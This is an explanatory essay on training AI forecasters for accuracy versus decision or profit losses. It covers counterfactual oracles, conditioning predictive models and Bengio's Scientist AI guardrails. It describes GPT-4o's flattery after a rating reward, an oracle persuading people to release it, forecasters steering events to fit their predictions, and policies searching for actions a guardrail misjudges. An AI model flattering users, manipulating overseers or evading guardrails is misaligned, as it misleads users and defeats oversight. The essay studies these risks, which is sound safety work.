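Ratings give chatbot developers a direct measure of what users like. In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that caused GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, to flatter users. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. OpenAI also said that such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

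People give the same kind of rating to forecasts in conversations. Someone who asks whether their restaurant will survive its first year may rate the answer long before anyone knows the outcome, whereas the Weather Channel's viewers could see whether it rained. If people give a thumbs-up to 80% of encouraging answers and 50% of discouraging ones, the reward favours encouragement regardless of the evidence about the restaurant.

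The GPT-4o episode is evidence that a large developer added a usefulness reward and regretted the result. The complaints were about praise and agreement, so the episode isn't evidence that the model's probabilities changed.

### Tools that become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool. It would recommend actions and leave people to carry them out, as Google Maps shows the best route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern replied to this kind of proposal in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. "Want" in the title is a metaphor for commercial pressure. The essay makes two arguments.

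There are two arguments for building agents instead of systems that only advise. The first is that a person who has to read the advice and carry it out is too slow in a fast market or a cyberattack, so companies that let the system act will tend to beat companies that don't. The second is that agents also make better predictors. A system that can choose what to read, when to run a calculation and how long to think will learn and forecast better than one that passively processes whatever it receives. On this view, even a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to build an agent.

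Forecasting has moved in the direction Gwern described. Prediction Arena runs language models as autonomous traders, and some of the best recent forecasters search for their own evidence. Lee and colleagues list AI-assisted trading as a promising application of trained forecasters.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. AlphaBet, the forecaster that Ye and colleagues trained to search a news archive, improved more by reporting better probabilities than by finding better articles. Xu and colleagues conclude that greater agency is not by itself evidence of greater accuracy. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasters of numerical series left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

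Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argued in 2019 that developers can provide very capable AI as many services with limited tasks, and can compete commercially without combining them into one agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* is a small example of this division, with one component estimating the probability and another deciding how much to stake.

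That division weakens the link between Gwern's argument and the training of forecasters. Customers who want a system that trades may not care whether the part that outputs probabilities learned from profits or from the Brier score. If the separate parts perform as well as a system trained end to end, developers have no commercial reason to distort the probabilities. Liu's tutorial suggests that the separate parts will perform worse when the forecaster is too simple to represent the truth. Gwern's essay predicts that companies will put forecasters inside agents, but concluding that they will also train the forecasters on outcomes requires the further claim that end-to-end training works better for that product.

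### Reasons to keep scoring accuracy

Accuracy also has some commercial advantages. A developer can calculate a Brier score for any question with a known answer, without modelling customers, fees or the supply of willing traders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranks models and human experts on one such scale, where lower scores are better. The best model in that update, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.081.

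A low Brier score can mislead buyers, because easy questions produce low scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecaster that always predicts the base rate, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) subtracts the model's score from the market's. An undated preprint, *Beyond Brier*, shows that this subtraction doesn't change the ranking if all forecasters answer the same questions, because the market's score on each question is the same for everyone. Developers can thus report an "edge over the market" to buyers and keep a proper score. The edge will look unimpressive, though, because *Foresight Arena* gives an expected value of only about 0.01 to 0.03 in heavily traded markets, where prices are already nearly calibrated.

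Regulated buyers often need forecasts that someone else can check. Under international banking rules dating from 1996, banks that use their own models to set capital for trading risk must estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors count how often the actual loss was larger. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should have two or three such days. If there are five or more, the supervisor can require more capital. A bank would find a lower estimate useful because it frees money for trading, so the rule holds the bank accountable for the estimate's accuracy.

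The check counts exceptions but ignores their size. Tests of this kind also can't detect every distortion, as Jain and Perchet showed for calibration tests. But the check gives the buyer a reason to ask for a number with a fixed meaning, which a forecaster trained only on the buyer's profits might not supply.

### Scoring on profit and training on profit

Prophet Arena and Prediction Arena evaluate finished models by their returns. *Beyond Forecasting* changes the betting rule without changing the forecasts. This work is good evidence that researchers and companies care about returns, but it doesn't show that they train models on returns by gradient descent. OpenForecaster, FutureWorld and AlphaBet, the language-model forecasters with published training methods, were trained on Brier-type rewards. The clear cases of training on financial outcomes come from operations research. For example,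 Donti and colleagues trained a model on the cost of ordering too much or too little stock.

Evaluation becomes a weak form of training when a developer uses it to choose which version to keep. *Prediction Arena* describes its benchmark as creating "natural selection pressure". Krueger and colleagues found that selection among copies could lead a forecaster to steer even though its loss was squared error. Selection on profit would work the same way, but with a less suitable score than squared error.

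It would also be noisy. With the 25-cent contract above, an honest forecaster earns 5 cents per contract on average, but the result of one contract has a standard deviation of about 46 cents. After 100 separate bets, the forecaster would have lost money about 11% of the time. A developer who kept the most profitable of many versions would often keep a lucky one, and versions that bet heavily would be overrepresented among the most profitable because their results vary most.

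Holding contracts also gives a forecaster an interest in one particular outcome. A forecaster scored on squared error would improve its expected score by 0.01 if something it did or published moved the chance of an event from 50% to either 60% or 40%. A trader with 100 Yes contracts would gain $10 on average from the rise and lose $10 from the fall. Neither can influence an event such as the weather, but for a company's earnings call or a close vote, the trader has a reason to push in one direction, and that reason grows with the number of contracts it holds.

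## Safety designs that depend on a pure predictor

Several proposals for safe AI need a forecaster with no stake in the events it forecasts, so that people can use its answers for research or planning, or to block harmful actions by other systems. These proposals make different assumptions about training, and decision-aware training violates only some of those assumptions.

### Answers that nobody reads

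In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would trick or persuade people into releasing the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can still earn rewards after people read its answer will give the answer that gets it released.

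Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, a program hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. On every other occasion, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. If $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the answer, the reward is

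$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody read the prediction. If investors read it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but the predictions investors read stayed wrong, as the design implies. For example, a company that would have made 10 makes 13 if investors read a prediction of 10, and only a prediction of 17.5 would be correct once they read it.

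This kind of error can be useful. In the town with the sluice gate, no single forecast stays true once the town hears it. If the gate would stay shut without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle reports a flood probability of 0.80. The town then opens the gate, and the probability falls to 0.25. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that become false because someone acts on them.

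Under this design, the town has no forecast on erased mornings. The shut gate then raises the chance of a flood by 55 percentage points, so if a flood causes a loss of 100 and the program erases one answer in a hundred, the average loss is 0.55 a morning. The oracle can also answer only questions that a program can check after an erasure. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has an incentive to give a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The town also can't replace a hidden forecast with one from another oracle, because each oracle might then predict a world in which people read the other's answer.

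*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version of the oracle in which answers are erased only in the model it uses for planning. Users therefore receive every answer, but that part of the model is never tested against a real unread answer.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that an erasure amounts to picking a training example at random. If the oracle can't predict which answers the program will hide, it can't distinguish training from use, so good behaviour in one should carry over to the other. The essay also lists safety problems that this doesn't solve, and objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as both safe and useful. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* focuses more on what the model learns. It argues that an oracle blind to every effect of its predictions would be ideal but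 is unlikely to arise by default, and that counterfactual training helps only to the extent that it produces this blindness.

### Conditioning a model of text

Developers train language models to predict text that already exists. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest thinking of such a model as predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the internet. Prompting the model then means supposing that the camera has recorded certain text, and the model predicts what would come next. For example, a user could suppose that a researcher has started a project and ask for a document written a year later.

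A user can suppose observations in this way, but not the facts behind them. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera, so that the picture still shows the diamond. Supposing that the camera shows a diamond therefore doesn't rule out the theft. For this reason, they warn against choosing actions by the camera pictures those actions are predicted to produce, and look for uses that don't depend on knowing what is behind the screen.

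Hubinger and colleagues' proposal requires a model that is a predictor internally and is also myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction at that point and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They say that knowing only that a model was trained on a prediction task isn't enough to use it safely, because it might do anything in unfamiliar situations. They are optimistic that training can produce a predictor because prediction is a simple objective, and so perhaps an easy one to instil. Their main worry is that even an accurate predictor could be dangerous, because it might correctly predict that another, malicious AI wrote the text in question, and then write what that AI would have written.

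Hubinger and colleagues count some reinforcement learning as a form of conditioning, provided that a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the tuned model close to the original. If the original model gives a text $x$ the probability $p_0(x)$, the reward is $r(x)$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best tuned model has

$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as a Bayesian update, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. For example, suppose that on mornings with a true flood probability of 0.30, the original model writes "30%" four times in five and "95%" otherwise. The hesitant town evacuates only at 0.4 or above, so a report of "30%" costs it 30 on average and a report of "95%" costs it 20. With a decision reward equal to minus the cost and $\beta = 5$, the tuned model writes "95%" on about 65% of these mornings.

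The tuned model is still a conditional version of the original, but it now predicts the report one would expect to see given something like "this report kept the town's costs low". Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback.

### What the Scientist AI is trained towards

Bengio and colleagues give the most explicit requirements. The core of their Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. It learns from a dataset that the developer fixes before training starts. A process called contextualization marks measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat enters the data as a record that the page made this claim. To explain the record, the Predictor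 must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask about the world instead of what a person would say about it, and the Predictor is less likely to imitate the goals expressed in human writing. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, they would start from random parameters instead of an existing language model.

If the Predictor's answers affect events, records of those events may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but they can't affect the run that produced the answers.

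The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what the dataset supports given a prior, the probabilities assumed before seeing any data. For a simple case, suppose every flood probability was equally plausible beforehand and the river flooded on 30 of 100 similar mornings. The posterior probability of a flood on the next such morning is 31/102, or about 0.304. If $P_n$ is the posterior after $n$ records, the training objective $J$ must satisfy

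$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n.$$

The loss has to be positive if the Predictor departs from the posterior on any question in its range, including questions about the future and about the effects of its own answers. This is a more demanding requirement than using a strictly proper score for flood forecasts. Bengio and colleagues sketch an objective in two parts. One fits explanations to the past, and the other applies them to questions about the future, with a stop-gradient so that errors about the future can't change the Predictor's beliefs about the past.

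When a forecast can affect events, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a particular number. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release, preferably a number that stays true after its release. In the bank example, where 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 are all honest reports, Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold choose the one with the least predicted harm, 0.10, using written rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the least committal forecast. That would be 0.60, and the bank would probably fail.

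When no forecast would remain accurate once released, the Scaffold can release the one with roughly the smallest error. For the town with the sluice gate, that is a forecast just above 0.5. The town then opens the gate, so the forecast overstates the risk by about 25 percentage points.

### Shuffling the future

LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the forecast come true. To remove such incentives, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the real or predicted consequences of deploying its answers. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that if training counted the future errors a model expected to make, training could favour biased predictions that led engineers to give the model more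 computing power.

The formal version, consequence-invariance, uses a shuffle of possible worlds, where each world is a complete history. A shuffle $\sigma$ is allowed only if every event keeps its prior probability and nothing in the past changes, including the dataset and everything that could have caused it. The Predictor's released answers belong to the future. For example, $\sigma$ could swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year.

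Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the shuffled question. A predictor is invariant if $Q(y\mid x) = Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$ for every question, and an objective is invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. A training process is invariant if its chance of moving from one predictor to another in a single step equals its chance of moving between their shuffled counterparts. Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the Predictor during training, because a randomly initialized network makes different errors on a question and its shuffled version. The honest posterior is invariant, since shuffling changes neither the prior nor the dataset that determine it.

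The main example is a random walk. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast for that step, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a forecaster could push the marker almost anywhere while staying calibrated.

One shuffle swaps left and right in every future step and forecast. If an invariant Predictor gives a step right a probability of 0.75 at position 2, it must give a step left 0.75 at position −2. At position 0 it must give each direction 0.5. A forecaster that drives the marker to +5 gives a step right 0.75 at every position below 5, including both 2 and −2, so it isn't invariant.

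Bengio and colleagues note that a forecaster that passes the mirror shuffle may still drive the marker back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A forecaster that gives 0.75 to a step away from 0 on either side also passes. Its expected squared error in use would be 0.1875 for each such step, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster that always reported 0.5, so this shuffle alone doesn't rule out steering towards predictability. The worded ban does rule out training on that error, because the error is a consequence of deployment. If the marker instead started at a random point on a circle, no position would be special, and an invariant forecaster couldn't drive it towards any chosen one. The protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them.

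### How likely a dangerous Predictor is

Training may stop before it reaches the honest posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also need an argument about imperfect Predictors. They place each Predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, as calculated from the honest posterior. If the harm has a 1% chance without the system, a limit of 0.7 lets that chance rise to about 2%.

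They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. If $\nu_t(\text{dangerous})$ is the chance that the Predictor is dangerous after $t$ training steps, then for every $t$

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

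After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most the largest dangerous share any band had before training, times the most that training can multiply it. The average across bands therefore can't exceed that product. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of producing a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

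It is hard to show that the two numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio uses an analogy with Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, the chance of finding them all by random play is about $10^{-200}$. The paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

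The rarity argument is much weaker without independent errors, because one network produces every answer from the same parameters. A single fault could be enough to make the guardrail approve harmful answers. Suppose a Predictor answers ordinary questions well but hasn't learned that releasing its answers can affect the harm. Its harm estimates with and without release are then equal, so their difference is zero, and a guardrail with any positive threshold approves everything. This takes one omission, whereas the chatbot calculation assumes 10,000 separate errors.

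Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their objective must give a minimum weight to safety questions, so this omission would raise the loss, and errors on many questions would usually move a Predictor into a different loss band. But $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of such Predictors in any band, so the bound is weak if they are common in even one. The paper acknowledges that they may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors vary widely with little change in loss.

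For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they rely on consequence-invariance. If no training signal distinguishes Predictors by the effects of their outputs, training can favour dangerous ones only through accidental correlations, for example with the size of their gradients. They apply the same reasoning to a Predictor that has learned to search for outputs that serve an aim of its own, arguing that training does not directly select for the harmful pattern of errors, whatever produces it.

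### Limits and objections

Neither number in the bound can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band can refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none doesn't prove the claim. The argument leaves out misuse, uncoordinated mistakes and interactions between several Predictors, and it holds only if the designers specified the right harm. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the sorting process but no finished algorithm, and they leave testing their assumptions on a real system to future work.

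The guardrail could also fail with a perfectly honest Predictor. Suppose it approves any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1. If 50 approved answers each raised them by just under 0.1, and the increases accumulated, the probability of harm would rise from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the guarded posterior as a further assumption, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

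A Predictor's answers might also leave out information it has learned. Bengio concedes that the design doesn't fully solve this problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will at worst answer "unknown", and its confident answers can be trusted. A guardrail can then treat "unknown" as unsafe. This guarantee is asymptotic, but an actual system will have limited data and computation.

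In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin objected that anyone can turn such a predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio agrees, and plans to build agents in roughly this way. He thinks the main risk is that a clever policy will find actions the guardrail misjudges. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, a policy that tries 1,000 unrelated harmful proposals has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Part of his remedy is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer well. An honest Predictor doesn't make the combined system harmless, because that system can still pursue a goal, just as an accurate cost forecaster combined with a rule that picks the cheapest action pursues low costs.

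### Decision losses under these requirements

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss decision-focused learning, so the entries in this table are inferences from their definitions.

| Training | Is the objective or selection score unchanged by shuffling the future? | Is it lowest only at the honest answer? | Is it free of signals about consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on old records | Yes | Only for the kinds of morning recorded | Yes |
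| Decision loss on old records | Yes | No | Depends on the wording |
| Decision loss with feedback from deployment | No | Not in general | No |
| Choosing the version with the best decisions on old records | Yes | No | Depends on the wording |
| Choosing the version with the best decisions in use | No | Not in general | No |

**Decision loss on past data.** This loss uses only answers about recorded days, which a shuffle does not change. A predictor and its shuffled counterpart therefore lead to the same actions and incur the same costs on those days, so $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. This holds for the town's exact decision loss, for SPO+ and for any other loss calculated from old records and a fixed cost table. The training process must be invariant too, which depends on how an update about recorded days changes answers about the future. The same condition applies to training with squared error.

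But the objective fails the other requirement. On mornings with a true flood probability of 0.30, the exact decision loss is the same for reports of 0.30 and 0.95. SPO+ favours 0.10, and the exact loss for the hesitant town favours 0.40 or more. An objective can thus be indifferent to the future and still reward a false report. The safety argument needs the objective's loss bands to measure distance from the honest posterior, and they no longer do.

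A guardrail trained on its own decisions may report probabilities that are unreliable at other thresholds. Suppose it blocks actions with an estimated probability of harm above 0.2. For an action with a true probability of 0.10, its decision loss is the same whether it reports 0.10 or 0.01, because both lead to approval. If the developer later lowers the threshold to 0.05, a guardrail that reports 0.01 would still approve the action, while the accurate report of 0.10 would block it.

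It is less clear whether this training breaks the informal ban on consequence signals. The loss uses the cost of what the town would have done with the forecast, but no town received that forecast and the day it covers has passed. Fornasiere and colleagues word the requirement more strictly: the trained estimator must not depend on any choice of utility function over the effects of its predictions. Decision-aware training does not meet this requirement, because changing the town's cost table can change the reports. The formal definition therefore allows training that the stricter wording forbids. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between their formal and informal requirements to future work.

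Training with squared error on flood records doesn't satisfy the full requirement either. The model reports 0.30 where the posterior in the simple example is 0.304, and the records don't determine its answers to questions they don't cover. Adding squared error to the exact decision loss can bring it up to the same standard as squared error alone, if users act optimally on the forecast and the model can represent the truth.

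A counterfactual oracle trained with a decision loss would have the same problem. Nobody acts on a hidden forecast, so a program would have to calculate what the town would have paid if it had acted on the forecast. The oracle would gain nothing by influencing the river, but the loss would still not penalize it for reporting 0.95 instead of 0.30.

Suppose a forecaster's decision loss uses feedback from deployment. Someone profits whenever the marker in the random walk moves right, and the forecaster is trained on that profit. A forecaster that always assigns a probability of 0.75 to a step right earns more than its mirror image, which assigns 0.25. The objective scores a predictor differently from its shuffled counterpart, so it isn't invariant.

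The same requirement excludes some schemes that make honesty optimal. For example, the score that added a small accuracy term to the town's utility fails because it rewards dry days. The ban as worded also excludes zero-sum scoring between two forecasters if it uses live outcomes. But a developer who follows the ban can't steer the forecaster wrongly through a mistake in the cost table, such as leaving out the farm that the diverted water ruins.

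Weekly retraining falls between the two cases. The rules allow last week's outcomes to enter a new dataset as ordinary records of past events. Each run can meet the formal requirement even though the previous run's forecasts shaped its data. A series of such runs could still push the hesitant town's reports up each round, or leave the bank's forecast at 0.90.

**Choosing checkpoints by decision quality.** Developers usually save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep one. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose based on scores calculated from the fixed dataset, and forbid choosing by results after deployment. Decision quality on old records would be allowed, but it can't distinguish a version that reports 0.95 from one that reports 0.30.

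Selecting versions of a forecaster by their live results could make a rare dangerous type much more common, even if every gradient step used only squared error on old records. Suppose a developer repeatedly keeps the 20% of versions with the best live results and makes slightly altered copies of them. If dangerous versions always rank in that 20% and their copies stay dangerous, each round multiplies their share by five, the most this selection rule allows. Ten rounds multiply it by almost ten million, so a type that began as one version in a billion would make up about 1% of the population.

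## What accuracy-only training protects against, and what it costs

A developer who trains a forecaster only for accuracy gives up direct control over the decisions people make from its forecasts. In return, the developer hopes for forecasts that mean the same thing to every reader and a system whose goals people can see and change. That hope is reasonable for a forecaster trained on fixed records of rainfall and floods, but much less reasonable for one that keeps learning from live results or that learned from human writing.

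### Values in a rule that people can read

The town's threshold of 0.2 follows from its costs, so anyone on the council can read the rule, argue about it and change it. If the cost of an evacuation rises to 40, the council can raise the threshold to 0.4 without retraining an honest forecaster. On days with a true flood probability of 0.30, the town would then stay home, at an average cost of 30. A forecaster that had learned under the old costs to report 0.95 on those days would still cause an evacuation, at a cost of 40.

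Businesses have the same reason to keep the forecast and the decision separate. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, point out that a manager can examine a prediction, ask what would follow if the constraints changed, and use it as she sees fit. Some aims are also hard to write into a loss. Abolghasemi (2022), in *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation*, favours training forecasts and decisions together, but admits that it isn't clear how to embed non-monetary objectives or personal judgment. For example, the town may not want to move a nursing home at night, and with a separate forecast the council can weigh that on the day.

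A forecast trained only for accuracy still depends on the developer's judgments about what counts as a flood and which errors the loss penalizes most. These choices affect every user, but the developer can state them in a sentence or two, which is harder to do for what a network learned from a cost table.

People can also check the forecasts against actual floods. This works for any forecaster, but a bad result is more informative under accuracy-only training. If floods follow only 30% of the reports of 0.95, something has gone wrong, such as a faulty gauge or a change in the river. A forecaster with decision-aware training could produce the same record because its loss rewarded those reports, so the operator couldn't tell from the record whether a gauge was broken or the training had worked as designed.

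Liu's tutorial has an example of what a decision loss can miss. A driver chooses between a road with a known cost and one whose cost varies with conditions. If the second road becomes far more expensive in conditions where the driver would avoid it anyway, the best decisions don't change. A loss that scores only decisions therefore doesn't penalize a forecaster for missing the increase, though whoever maintains the road would want to know about it.

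Checking forecasts against outcomes does little to catch errors about very rare events. Suppose a guard estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. After 500 cases, there would still be a 61% chance that no disaster had happened to reveal the error.

A single accurate probability also serves people with different aims. Suppose the town and the hospital each had their own decision-aware forecaster, and the true probability one day was 0.30. The town's forecaster could report 0.95 and the hospital's 0.05, and each would lead its user to the right action, but residents who saw both bulletins could not tell what the risk was.

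### A maximizer on top

A program that uses honest forecasts to pick the lowest-cost action is still optimizing for low cost, and with perfect forecasts it takes the same actions as a perfect system trained on decisions. A critic can fairly say that the people affected by those actions gain nothing from the forecaster's honesty.

The critic is right that a program can still take harmful actions when it uses forecasts trained only for accuracy. If the cost table leaves out the farm's crop, the program opens the town's sluice gate and ruins the crop. But the flood probabilities on the council's screen are still correct, so a council member who adds the cost of losing the crop can see that the gate should stay shut. If the forecaster had been trained on the faulty table, the probabilities themselves could mislead her.

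So the separation protects people's ability to notice a bad goal and change it, but only if someone is looking. If a program opens the gate within seconds of each forecast, the council has no chance to do this. Bengio and colleagues want any goals a system needs to be written in explicit code that people can audit, but their proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built on their Predictor.

### Live results, human writing and later training

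Accuracy scoring stops protecting against steering once live results enter the score. For example, a forecaster could then score better by talking the town out of opening its gate. "Trained only for accuracy" is therefore an incomplete safety claim. A buyer should also ask when the developer fixed the dataset, what went into it and how the developer chose between finished versions.

A language model trained only for accuracy can still learn distorted probabilities from its training text. Suppose a town's press office writes "40%" in its bulletins whenever the true flood probability is 30%, because it wants people to move. A model trained to predict the text of those bulletins is most accurate when it also writes "40%", because its loss measures how well it predicts the bulletins rather than the floods. The same training could also teach the model to imitate the writers' aims.

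Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to record the bulletin as something the press office said. This assumes that facts explain a body of text more compactly than other explanations do, and that a model will still distinguish "this is so" from "someone said this" in subjects where it has seen few verified facts. They say both assumptions still need empirical support. A forecaster that learned only from rain gauges and flood records doesn't need either assumption.

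Later training can also undo the safeguard, because accuracy-only training doesn't lock a model's parameters. If the town's supplier took an honest forecaster and trained it further on a smoothed decision loss or on SPO+, the forecaster's report of 0.30 would drift away from the truth. Experiments by Taylor and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of additional training examples can change a language model's behaviour.

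This objection applies to almost any safety training, so it is not an argument for decision-aware training. But it means the safeguard covers only one frozen version of a forecaster, and anyone who changes the parameters has to check the forecasts again.

### What the theory says about the price

The downside of accuracy-only training depends mostly on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. If no setting does, the model is misspecified.

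Hu and colleagues use a small example to show that accuracy-first training can lead to better decisions than decision-aware training when the model is well specified. There are two actions, and the cheaper one depends on whether a feature is above or below zero. The observed costs are noisy, and the model has to learn one number, the feature value at which to switch actions. Accuracy-first training estimates that value from the average size of the prediction errors, while decision-aware training picks the value that would have given the lowest total cost on the training data.

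In their simulations, ten times as much data cut regret to about a tenth under accuracy-first training but only to about a fifth under decision-aware training. The decision loss is the same for every switching point between two neighbouring records, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. This flatness, which also leaves a report of 0.95 uncorrected, slows learning.

Their general result depends on how often the best two actions are nearly tied. They describe this with a number $\alpha$, which is larger when near-ties are rarer. For $n$ records, and leaving out some slowly growing factors, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to

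$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}\ \text{(accuracy-first)},\qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}\ \text{(decision-aware)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, both rates are $n^{-1/2}$. The small example has $\alpha = 1$, which gives $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-2/3}$, close to what the simulations showed.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a similar result for non-linear costs such as the newsvendor's. With a well-specified model and enough data, accuracy-first training is no more likely than training on decision outcomes to exceed any given level of regret. When the model is misspecified, the order reverses.

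The theorem leaves a practical gap, because no real model is exactly right, and on this account the smallest misspecification would reverse the ranking. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization*, fill it by asking how wrong the model is and how much data there is. In simplified form, they write the regret as

$$\text{regret} \approx \kappa + \frac{A}{\sqrt n} + \frac{G}{n}.$$

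Here $\kappa$ is the permanent loss from having the wrong model, $A$ is a random term that averages zero, and $G$ reflects how hard it is to estimate parameters from limited data. Decision-aware training never has a higher $\kappa$ than accuracy-first training, and its $A$ is zero. Accuracy-first training tends to have a smaller $G$ when the model is nearly right.

Suppose accuracy-only training has a $\kappa$ of 0.1 and an average $G$ of 50, and decision-aware training has a $\kappa$ of 0 and an average $G$ of 150. With 100 records, accuracy-only training has an average regret of 0.6 and decision-aware training has 1.5. With 1,000 records both have 0.15, and with 10,000 they have 0.105 and 0.015, respectively. A developer with a slightly wrong model therefore loses nothing by training only for accuracy when data is scarce, but ends up with higher regret when data is plentiful.

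### What the benchmarks show

In the largest comparison, Mandi and colleagues tested ten decision-aware methods against accuracy-only training on seven problems. In one, a linear model predicts the cost of each road on a grid, and a program finds the cheapest route. They made the true relation between features and costs more and more curved, which made the linear model increasingly wrong.

When the true relation was linear, accuracy-only training had the lowest regret, with SPO+ slightly behind and the other methods much worse. When the relation was most curved, nine of the ten decision-aware methods beat it. Accuracy-only training also did very well at choosing investments, where SPO+ was slightly better in most settings but four other decision-aware methods were worse. Mandi and colleagues also cite a study of delivery routes in which decision-aware training had no advantage, which the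 researchers attributed to having fewer than 200 training examples.

Jeon and colleagues report regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible decision and 1 is a deliberately bad one. The last column gives results for the version of their method that uses a direction halfway between the two gradients throughout training.

| Problem | Accuracy loss only | Decision loss only | Both gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
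| Choosing items of equal weight | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.066 |
| Choosing items of different weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.201 |
| Choosing websites for advertising | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.102 |
| The same, with 500 irrelevant quantities to predict | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.278 |
| Choosing investments | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.504 |

Decision-aware training did better on average on every problem except investments, but the results varied widely between runs. On the first advertising problem, the gap between the two single losses is 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.29. The clearest difference in the table is on the problem with 500 irrelevant quantities, where using both gradients and using accuracy alone differ by more than three standard errors.

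Fading out the accuracy gradient during training worked about as well as keeping it to the end. So a developer who wants better decisions has little reason to drop the accuracy loss late in training, though keeping it doesn't guarantee honest forecasts.

A decision-trained forecast may still contain useful information. According to Abolghasemi's review, Wilder and colleagues found that decision-aware models were often less accurate than accuracy-first models, but they led to much better decisions and their predictions correlated better with the truth. A forecaster can rank options well but get their scale wrong, and someone with outcome data may be able to correct the scale afterwards.

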